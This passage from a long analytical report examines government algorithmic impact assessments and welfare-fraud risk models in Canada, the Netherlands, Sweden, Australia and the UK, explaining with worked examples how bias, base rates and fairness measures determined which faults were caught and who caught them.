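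The assessment rated the system at level II and its effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", mainly because the system could approve applications but not refuse them. It stated that the algorithm was not difficult to explain, but gave little detail about which characteristics of an application the software used, how it defined complexity, or how the sorting affected processing times. The peer review gave more detail, identifying the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and describing how IRCC had trained and checked it.

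Applicants knew little of this. On Reddit, they tried to work out from one another's cases how much money was enough, whether their nationality counted against them and how long they would have to wait. One person saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. Others wrote about job offers that might expire or parents who might not arrive in time for a birth. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment does not account for delay as a harm and does little to help applicants understand decisions or to show how the system affects people in different countries.

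Software that can't refuse anyone can still harm people by putting their applications in a slower queue, and a rating based on the lack of automated refusals misses this. The 2025 form has a question about whether people could suffer from not being subject to a tool, which might prompt a team to think about the slower queue. However, the question appears only if the team answers that the tool applies to fewer than 100% of clients, so a team whose software sorts every application would never see it.

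The study doesn't show that the software is faulty. The Reddit users couldn't tell how the software had sorted their applications, and officers made all the refusals that the users complained about. More applications or fewer staff could explain the longer waits. Researchers would need IRCC's records to find out whether the sorting was unfair. Among applicants whom officers eventually approved, they could compare how many of each nationality had gone into the slower queue and how much longer those applicants had waited.

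Das and colleagues also blame the format, reporting that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The 2025 wording has more, with about ten questions that need a written answer in the section on reasons for automation alone. The employment department's assessment, on the older form, also had plenty of space for explanations, and the team filled much of it with the same paragraph. More space would probably not help much. Written answers earned no points in that assessment, so a careful explanation and a copied one had the same effect on the score.

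It can also be hard to find out who wrote the answers. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for software that handles work permit applications, lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A". The 2025 form has a field for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, so newer assessments should identify at least one responsible official.

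### What officials and immigration lawyers say

Benoit Deshaies of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the scheme, said in 2024 that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years but still varied (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). IT departments had often been in charge of the early ones. Deshaies's colleague Dawn Hall said that IRCC's assessments had become more rounded as people from more disciplines took part.

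Deshaies and Hall have probably discussed more of these assessments with departments than anyone else, and the 2025 questions are clearly better than the old ones. But Deshaies and Hall oversee the scheme they were describing, and they gave no measure of quality. The employment department's team used version 0.10.0, which came out in March 2023, so it was working about four years after the scheme began, and it reported consulting legal and privacy staff. Its assessment was still poor. Average quality may have risen anyway, but this case shows that contradictory and copied answers could still be published.

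The assessments can inform immigration lawyers even when departments fill them in poorly. According to Kaye, IRCC's assessments are the main public source of information about the software that affects the clients of William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the process. Tao and other lawyers had asked, with little success, for the department's analyses of how its software affected different groups. IRCC then published one alongside its assessment of a model for youth work permits, which the Open Government Portal released in November 2023. Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department categorised applicants.

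This kind of disclosure can help a lawyer challenge a decision or a researcher decide what to test. It could lead someone to find a fault, but probably after the software has affected people, which is too late to say the assessment caught it.

For both the youth work permits and the visitor visas, the most useful details came from a document attached to the questionnaire. Departments have less reason to produce such documents for systems with low scores. Because the employment department's model was rated level I, the department did not have to get a peer review or analyze the model's effects on different groups. The team's own low ratings therefore reduced the evidence outsiders could use to question those ratings.

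## Who found the faults in welfare fraud scoring

Canada's published assessments show what officials expected of their systems. Welfare fraud scoring, the technique in the housing benefit example, makes it possible to start instead from a known fault and check whether anyone had assessed the system and what they wrote. Regulators, auditors and journalists have examined several of these systems in detail. Known failures can't show what share of failures assessments catch, but they can show which stage failed in each case.

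### From old case files to a risk score

Rotterdam's model is the best documented, because the city gave journalists the model and the code used to build it. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how it worked. The city took the files of welfare recipients it had already investigated and labelled each file "fraud" or "no fraud". Each file contained 315 pieces of information, including the person's age, gender, neighbourhood and command of Dutch, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance.

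To find patterns that separated the two labels, a program then built 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier trees. The program added up the trees' results to give each person a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated, on average, the top 1,000.

A model built this way learns what past investigators found, which can differ from what claimants did. Suppose the Canadian housing benefit has 10,000 claimants who are recent immigrants and 90,000 who are not, and 5% of each group have misstated their income. Past investigators checked 5,000 of the immigrants and only 4,500 of the others, chosen at random within each group, and found that 250 immigrants and 225 others had misstated their income.

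If the department trains its model on all 100,000 claimants and treats everyone it never checked as honest, 2.5% of immigrants (250 out of 10,000) and 0.25% of the others will have misstatements on file. The model will learn that immigrants are ten times as risky, although the true rates are equal.

Rotterdam avoided that mistake by training only on people it had investigated. In the housing example, this would give the correct rate of 5% for both groups, but only if investigators chose people at random within each group and checked everyone equally thoroughly. If immigrants got home visits that revealed every wrong figure, while the others got a document check that revealed half of them, the files would show a rate of 5% for immigrants and 2.5% for the others. The files would also show a higher rate for immigrants if officers investigated them mostly after tip-offs and chose everyone else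 at random.

The bias can also carry over into the next version of the model, because that version is trained on files from investigations the current one selected. An agency can prevent this by also investigating some people at random, which gives it an independent estimate of how often each group makes mistakes.

### Why most flagged claimants can be honest

Even an unbiased model will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of the people who have cheated and only 10% of those who haven't. Among 100,000 claimants, the result depends heavily on how many have cheated:

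| Share who cheated | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 9,980 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 69% |

If b is the share of claimants who cheated, s the share of cheats the model flags and f the share of honest people it flags, then:

Share of flags that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

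At a 1% fraud rate, the model flags 11 honest people for each person it flags who committed fraud. An agency could still truthfully advertise it as eight times better than picking people at random.

Estimates of fraud rates vary widely with the definition of fraud. Fraud makes up an estimated 0.39% of benefits paid in France, and a 2016 estimate for the Netherlands was 0.2%, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. These are shares of money, so the share of people who cheat could be higher or lower. In Sweden, caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for a parental benefit and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them, according to Lighthouse Reports. But they didn't establish whether the parents had made the mistakes on purpose. The Swedish agency counted two or more wrong days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. A threshold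 of four days would have reduced that share to just over 6%.

A model that is good at finding mistakes may therefore be poor at finding fraud, and a claimant who ticked the wrong box can be investigated for fraud. The harm a flag does depends on what the agency does next. In Rotterdam, some people got a request for bank statements, while others got a home visit from investigators who reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

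### Two failures older than the duty to assess

The GDPR has required DPIAs since May 2018. Earlier system failures are not evidence of whether mandatory assessments work, although they may show what an assessment would have had to find.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the most famous example. The tax office wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. From 2013, the tax office used a risk model that learned from past applications to help choose which families to check. Braun and colleagues note that it is still unclear how large a part the model played in the scandal. The number of families harmed by the tax office's approach therefore can't be used as the number harmed by the model. The model is also easy to confuse with the FSV, a separate list of suspected fraudsters at the tax office.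 The FSV is the system that *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) links to the scandal.

In July 2020, about seven years after the model's launch, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input. The regulator found the tax office's approach, including its use of algorithms, "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation", in the words of DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The tax office has abandoned the model.

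Nationality was on the list of inputs, so no statistical test was needed to find this fault. An official filling in even a mediocre questionnaire would have had to write it down. The official might not have seen anything wrong with it, though, since people in the tax office knew about the input and kept it for years.

Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging scheme, began in 2015. The government compared what people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, divided by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and correctly declared no income for the second half while on benefits. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they declared nothing. The government would then bill them unless they could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

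The government had no duty to carry out an impact assessment, but it did get a warning before launch. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that using averaging in this way might not be consistent with the law, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission that investigated the scheme. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law. Tribunal members ruled against such debts from 2017, and the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It has since ended the scheme and refunded the money it collected.

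Lawyers identified the fault in the formula before launch, but the government didn't act on their advice. A mandatory assessment would have provided another place to record their doubts, possibly a public one. But if the assessment had stayed inside the same departments, the government might not have acted on it either.

### Older systems that stayed in use after 2018

Three other systems began before or around the time the GDPR took effect and ran for years afterwards. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidance that the DPIA duty also covered existing uses of data if their risks had changed. A retrained model or new inputs could have triggered it. No agency appears to have published a DPIA for any of the three systems before the fault came to light, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency skipped the assessment or did one that missed the problem.

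The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2011 to 2023, according to van Schie and colleagues, it used a risk score to decide which students to check for a false address. The score drew on the student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home, all of which can be related to ethnicity. For example, students in vocational education got higher scores than university students, and students with a migration background are more likely to be in vocational education.

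Lawyers noticed that nearly all their clients accused of student fraud had a migration background. Van Schie and colleagues put the figure at 97% of 397 students. Because these students had all gone to the lawyers, the figure doesn't measure how biased DUO's selection was. Students confident in dealing with officials might never have needed a lawyer. Still, 97% was high enough to justify a proper test, and journalists published the story in June 2023. The minister halted the algorithm, then apologised after an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC found indirect discrimination. The regulator called the algorithm "discriminatory in nature without any substantiation", DutchNews.nl reports. In November 2024 the government announced compensation for more than 10,000 students.

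This fault would have been harder to see on a form than the tax office's use of nationality, because an official could have thought it reasonable to suspect students who claimed to live a few streets from their parents. But DUO lacked evidence for its risk factors. A form requiring that evidence, and data on the background of the students the score selected, could have revealed the problem years before the lawyers did.

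### Rotterdam's unused bias check

Rotterdam began using its model in 2017, according to Braun and colleagues, or in 2018, according to van Schie and colleagues. The DPIA duty would clearly have covered a model launched after May 2018, but would have covered one launched in 2017 only if its risks had changed.

Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the 10% with the highest scores. But the internal handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed to the journalists that it had never used it. If an assessment form had asked whether the team had a bias test, the team could have truthfully answered yes. France's family benefits agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias either.

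In 2021, government-backed outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city paused the model that year. It told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had also found bias, which it had been unable to remove. Rotterdam deserves some credit for stopping a biased system two years before the press examined it in detail. But the pause came too late to count as a catch, since the city had by then used the scores for about four years and investigated thousands of people.

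The journalists' tests, published in 2023, are a good example of what outsiders can do with full access. They ran the model on its training data and checked how often each group scored in the top 10%. Comparing men with women this way can't show whether gender itself raises the score, because the women in the data might, for instance, be younger. So the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender variable. They repeated this for the other variables and ran the tests again on synthetic data, in case the training data distorted the results.

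The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people short of money and people with poor Dutch. One of the highest-scoring profiles was a mother struggling financially. The tests couldn't show whether these groups broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam, citing privacy, withheld the outcomes of its investigations. The training data also wasn't representative of the city's welfare recipients.

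The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 cases out of 100, the model's choices would find 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but a 50% improvement over chance doesn't justify sending inspectors into people's homes.

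Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have found the bias before launch, without running the model, by reviewing its 315 variables in light of Dutch welfare history. They are probably right about the most obvious variables. How well someone speaks Dutch is closely related to where they come from, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination. A careful reader of the list might have asked to remove those variables. But a reader couldn't have worked out how 500 decision trees would combine the rest, and removing the suspicious variables doesn't guarantee a fair score when others carry much of the same information. Amsterdam later tested for bias from the start when it developed its own welfare model, Smart Check.

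People in the Netherlands can now at least find out whether an assessment exists for some systems. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that the national algorithm register indicates whether a listed algorithm has had a DPIA or a FRAIA.

### The warnings Sweden's agency rejected

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had scored claimants since 2013, according to *Försäkringskassans användning av AI*, a question to a minister in the Swedish parliament. The agency used one of its models to choose which parents to investigate among those who had claimed money for staying home with a sick child.

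The agency had several warnings. Lighthouse Reports (2024) recounts that a government committee on privacy described the practice as "citizen profiling" in 2016. In 2018 the ISF, an independent inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model didn't treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned the inspectorate's methods. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, but the agency kept the model for another five years. Under the GDPR, this officer advises on DPIAs, so the 2020 note is the closest any of these European systems came to a warning from within the assessment process.

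The agency refused nearly every request from Lighthouse Reports for information about the model, but the inspectorate released the data behind its 2018 report. The data covered 6,129 people the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. That random sample makes the Swedish test more informative than the one in Rotterdam, because it shows how often each group made mistakes when the model did not choose whom to check.

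| Group, compared with its opposite | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to select those who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | Close to 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People earning less than the median | 2.97 times | More than 3 times |
| People without a university degree | More than 3.31 times | More than 3 times |

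In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so a higher rate of mistakes can't explain why the model selected them more often. People with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background to be under investigation despite having done nothing wrong, but the model's flags were also right 1.2 times as often for them. Both figures are standard measures of fairness, yet the first is evidence that the model was unfair to people with a foreign background and the second is evidence that it was fair. When two groups make mistakes at different rates, a model usually can't satisfy both measures at once, so an assessment that reports only a "passed" fairness test leaves out a key fact, which is the measure the test used.

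The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group failed the first step if its share of the people flagged was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. A group that made up half of the random sample could therefore make up almost 80% of those flagged and still pass. Only groups that failed went on to the second step, which measured how often the flags were right. Lighthouse Reports put the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with a university degree failed the first, because the model selected too few of them, and every group passed the second. The test would therefore have given the agency no reason to change the model that its inspectorate had found unequal. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the test.

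The agency didn't dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But parents may have to wait for their money during the investigation, and some told the journalists that they had been unable to pay for basic necessities.

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, gave the Lighthouse Reports article of November 2024 as one of the reasons. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November 2025 without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The inquiry may well have prompted the agency to withdraw the model, but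 the decision doesn't give the agency's reason.

The weakness extends beyond one agency. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) covered seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency. The office concluded in the full report (Riksrevisionen, 2026) that agencies mostly react to events and that their main shortcoming is in mapping discrimination risks beforehand, which is what an impact assessment is for. In its reply (Regeringen), the Swedish government agreed that this creates a clear risk of discrimination going unnoticed. It added that uncertainty about which methods they could use had partly held agencies back.

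### The UK department that found its own disparities

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) launched its model after the DPIA duty began, so it is the only one of the six systems that clearly had to be assessed before launch. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't manage until their first payment. Since May 2022 the department has used machine learning to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests.

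The public knows little about what the department concluded before launch. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister said the department had done an equalities assessment of its trials but had no plans to publish the trial results. In the department's entry in the government's transparency records, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the field for impact assessments repeats the conclusion of a July 2025 bias test and links to it, but lists no data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and nothing from before launch. The department withheld many other answers, including how many requests the model flags.

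The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept testing the model while it was in use. In February 2024, less than two years after launch, an internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public found out because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document under freedom of information law. In its annual report, the department had said only that its analysis raised no "immediate concerns", as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* points out. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises spending, then said the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department promised to publish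 its bias analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

The result, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is the most detailed bias test that any of the six agencies has published about its own system. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often staff then rejected the flagged requests, both relative to a comparison group. Multiplying the two gives roughly how many rejections the flags produced per request, which the department didn't report:

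| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Rejected, out of those flagged | Flagged and rejected, out of all requests | Department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 | Inconsistent, but a very small group |
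| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 | Consistent |
| People who reported an illness | People who didn't | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 | Consistent |

The department regarded a result as good if both figures were above 1 or both were below it, which is an odd test. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single people, but the flags led to only a fifth as many rejections, so checks on couples were far more likely to be wasted. The department counted this as a sign that the model was working. The flags were right about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which many statisticians would count in the model's favour, but the department called that result inconsistent.

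That doesn't show that the model treats foreigners fairly. In an invented example, the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and staff reject 20 of those, so 80 legitimate requests are delayed. The published ratios would then mean 227 flags for every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, with about 183 legitimate requests delayed. Non-UK nationals with a legitimate request would be more than twice as likely as UK nationals to face a check.

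The test also relies on staff to say which requests were fraudulent, so a wrongly rejected request counts as a success for the model. The department has reduced this problem by mixing the flagged requests with a control group and not telling staff which are which. The Dutch and Swedish agencies don't seem to have had this safeguard.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department felt able to test, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about others, such as race and disability. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department also says that nationality isn't a protected characteristic, but the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

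After finding these disparities, the department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. The harm to any one person is probably much smaller than in the Dutch cases. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, although even a day matters to someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money. The model assesses about a million people each year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

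The benefits are also small. In a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department says the model is 2.9 times better than a random sample at finding fraud. It also estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or 7.5%. If about the same share of requests were fraudulent, at most 22% of the flags would be right (2.9 × 7.5%), and at least 78% of flagged claimants would be honest. This is only a rough ceiling, but the department has the real number and could publish it.

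In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its own inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the department had shown it, in confidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and concludes that EU citizens are at no increased risk of disadvantage. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can flag non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often without using nationality, if it uses details that differ between them and everyone else. DUO's score didn't use ethnicity either. Unless the confidential evidence included a newer test, the department's own figures are a better guide. The department doesn't appear to have published a test of a retrained model.

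### Who found each fault

In four of the six cases, people inside government had found the fault, or seriously doubted that the system was legal, before the press wrote about it: the Australian lawyers, the Swedish inspectorate and data protection officer, Rotterdam's auditors and analysts, and the British department's statisticians. Only Rotterdam stopped its system as a result. A better questionnaire would therefore not have been enough in most of these cases, because the officials in charge already had the information it would have given them.

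No published DPIA, FRAIA or similar assessment caught any of the six faults. But five of the systems began before assessments became mandatory or at about that time, and the agency running the sixth hasn't published what it wrote before launch. These cases therefore provide at most one test of a mandatory assessment before launch, and its result is unknown.

| System and years in use | Assessment required | What the agency had in hand | Who found the fault | Time from launch | People affected | Present status |
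|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch childcare benefits model,** from 2013 | None at launch | No published assessment | Data protection regulator, 2020 | About 7 years | Thousands of families in the wider scandal; the model's share is unknown | Abandoned |
| **Robodebt, Australia,** 2015–2019 | None | Legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful | Government lawyers, 2014; tribunal members from 2017; conceded in court, 2019 | Before launch; about 4 years to the court case | About 433,000 | Ended, with refunds |
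| **DUO student grant checks,** 2011–2023 | None at launch; DPIA from 2018 if risks changed | No published assessment | Students' lawyers and journalists, 2023 | About 12 years | More than 10,000 due compensation | Stopped |
| **Rotterdam welfare model,** 2017 or 2018 to 2021 | DPIA, if launched or changed after May 2018 | A bias check that nobody ran | Outside auditors and the city, 2021; journalists' tests, 2023 | About 3 to 4 years | About 1,000 investigated a year | Paused in 2021 and since dropped |
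| **Swedish parental benefit model,** in use by 2017, withdrawn 2025 | None at launch; DPIA from 2018 if risks changed | Inspectorate's finding, 2018; data protection officer's doubts, 2020 | Inspectorate, 2018; journalists' tests, 2024 | Up to 5 years | 5,082 selected in the 2017 data | Withdrawn; regulator made no ruling |
| **DWP advances model,** since 2022 | DPIA | Equalities assessment of the trials, contents unpublished | The department, February 2024 | Just under 2 years | About a million scored a year; number flagged is secret | In use; department promised to retrain it |

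## What Amsterdam's live trial found after a full assessment

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city assessed the model on paper, tested it for bias, adjusted it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. This is the clearest documented case of a government catching a fault in such a system before the system did widespread harm. The city gave journalists the model and its records, so outsiders can see which step revealed the fault.

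### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated and save €2.4 million a year.

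The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see why an application scored highly. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

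Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the same investigation, describes two weaknesses in the training data. The city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement in labelling files as worth investigating. More than half of the training files had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

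### What the written assessments could examine

Smart Check had more documentation than most government systems. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, a machine translation of the city's entry on the system, lists a DPIA, a FRAIA and an ethics guide, and mentions a separate AI impact assessment and an information security scan.

The FRAIA has four parts. Officials first discuss why they want the algorithm, then the data and the algorithm itself, and then how staff will use and supervise its output. In the last part, they identify the fundamental rights the algorithm could affect, judge how serious the effect would be, and decide whether the algorithm's purpose justifies it.

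In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) reported on 15 trials of the FRAIA that Dutch public bodies carried out in 2023 with outside moderators. Many groups finished in the standard five hours, usually spread over two or three days, but others didn't. Between three and twenty people attended each session. Small groups sometimes couldn't answer the questions, and in large ones a few people did most of the talking. Some organisations didn't have all the specialists the form suggests, and several that wanted to take part had no staff available until 2024.

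Most participants liked the process, including those who had doubted its usefulness. In some trials, the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough for the group to take the case back to the officials responsible. But the report doesn't give the number of algorithms that changed as a result, and the Utrecht University researchers in principle had no access to the completed documents. The organisations had all volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues think this made the feedback more positive and the choice of algorithms less controversial. Utrecht University was also helping to evaluate a tool it had written, the FRAIA.

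The groups often had time for only an abstract discussion of data quality and the algorithm's performance. Straatman and colleagues write, "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." They add that a negative conclusion is a reason to change or drop an algorithm, but a positive one doesn't mean the organisation should go ahead. A discussion like this could have prompted Amsterdam to plan a bias test for Smart Check, but the city would still have had to run the test to learn the result.

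### The clients' council wanted the city to stop

The city also sought opinions on the project. The consultancy Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the city's data protection officer all approved it, but the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not.

City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using year of birth as an input was discriminatory, and that processing applicants' data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

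In response, the developers removed age and some other inputs and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. But they carried on with the project. The council stopped taking part after six months. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the council and that it would never have supported the idea.

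The city had a partial answer to the 3% figure, because the model looked for major errors of any kind and many errors aren't fraud. Its answer on democratic control was weaker. Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work and in the month the city had planned to start the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

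### The first test found bias against migrants

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

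These figures depend on how the city defined fairness. It compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated other common measures for the same model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
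| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city had chosen the measure with the smallest gap of the three on which non-Dutch applicants were worse off. Among people with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely than Dutch applicants to be flagged. The city's measure was the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, and equalizing it would not have made those chances equal. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34%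 chance of being flagged (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

The city's choice was defensible, and the law doesn't settle which measure is right. Dutch lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, according to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology.

The analysts also checked their own caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch people more often.

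### Reweighting the old files

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each old file counted in training. Suppose that staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western files and 40 of 100 Western files as worth investigating. If each labelled non-Western file counts as 0.83 of a file and each unlabelled one as 1.25, the non-Western total becomes 50 of each. The opposite weights do the same for the Western files, so the model no longer learns that one group is riskier. (These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.)

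The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still worse off than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Nobody can test every such combination because the groups soon become too small.

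### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although the city and the journalists give different start dates. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now had real consequences. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before any full investigation began, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

This time the model was biased in the other direction:

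| Groups compared | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Dutch wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men and women | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents and others | Not reported | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The result for parents comes from the journalists. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

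The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the right people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag, a score of 0.56, was too low. That would make sense for a model trained on files that mostly deserved investigation but used on applications that mostly didn't. The city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

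Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women applied and that the model wrongly flagged 80 (an invented figure) of the 1,600. A 22% gap would mean that 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women alike, about four in ten pilots of this size would produce a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. With 300 wrong flags, about one in ten would produce one.

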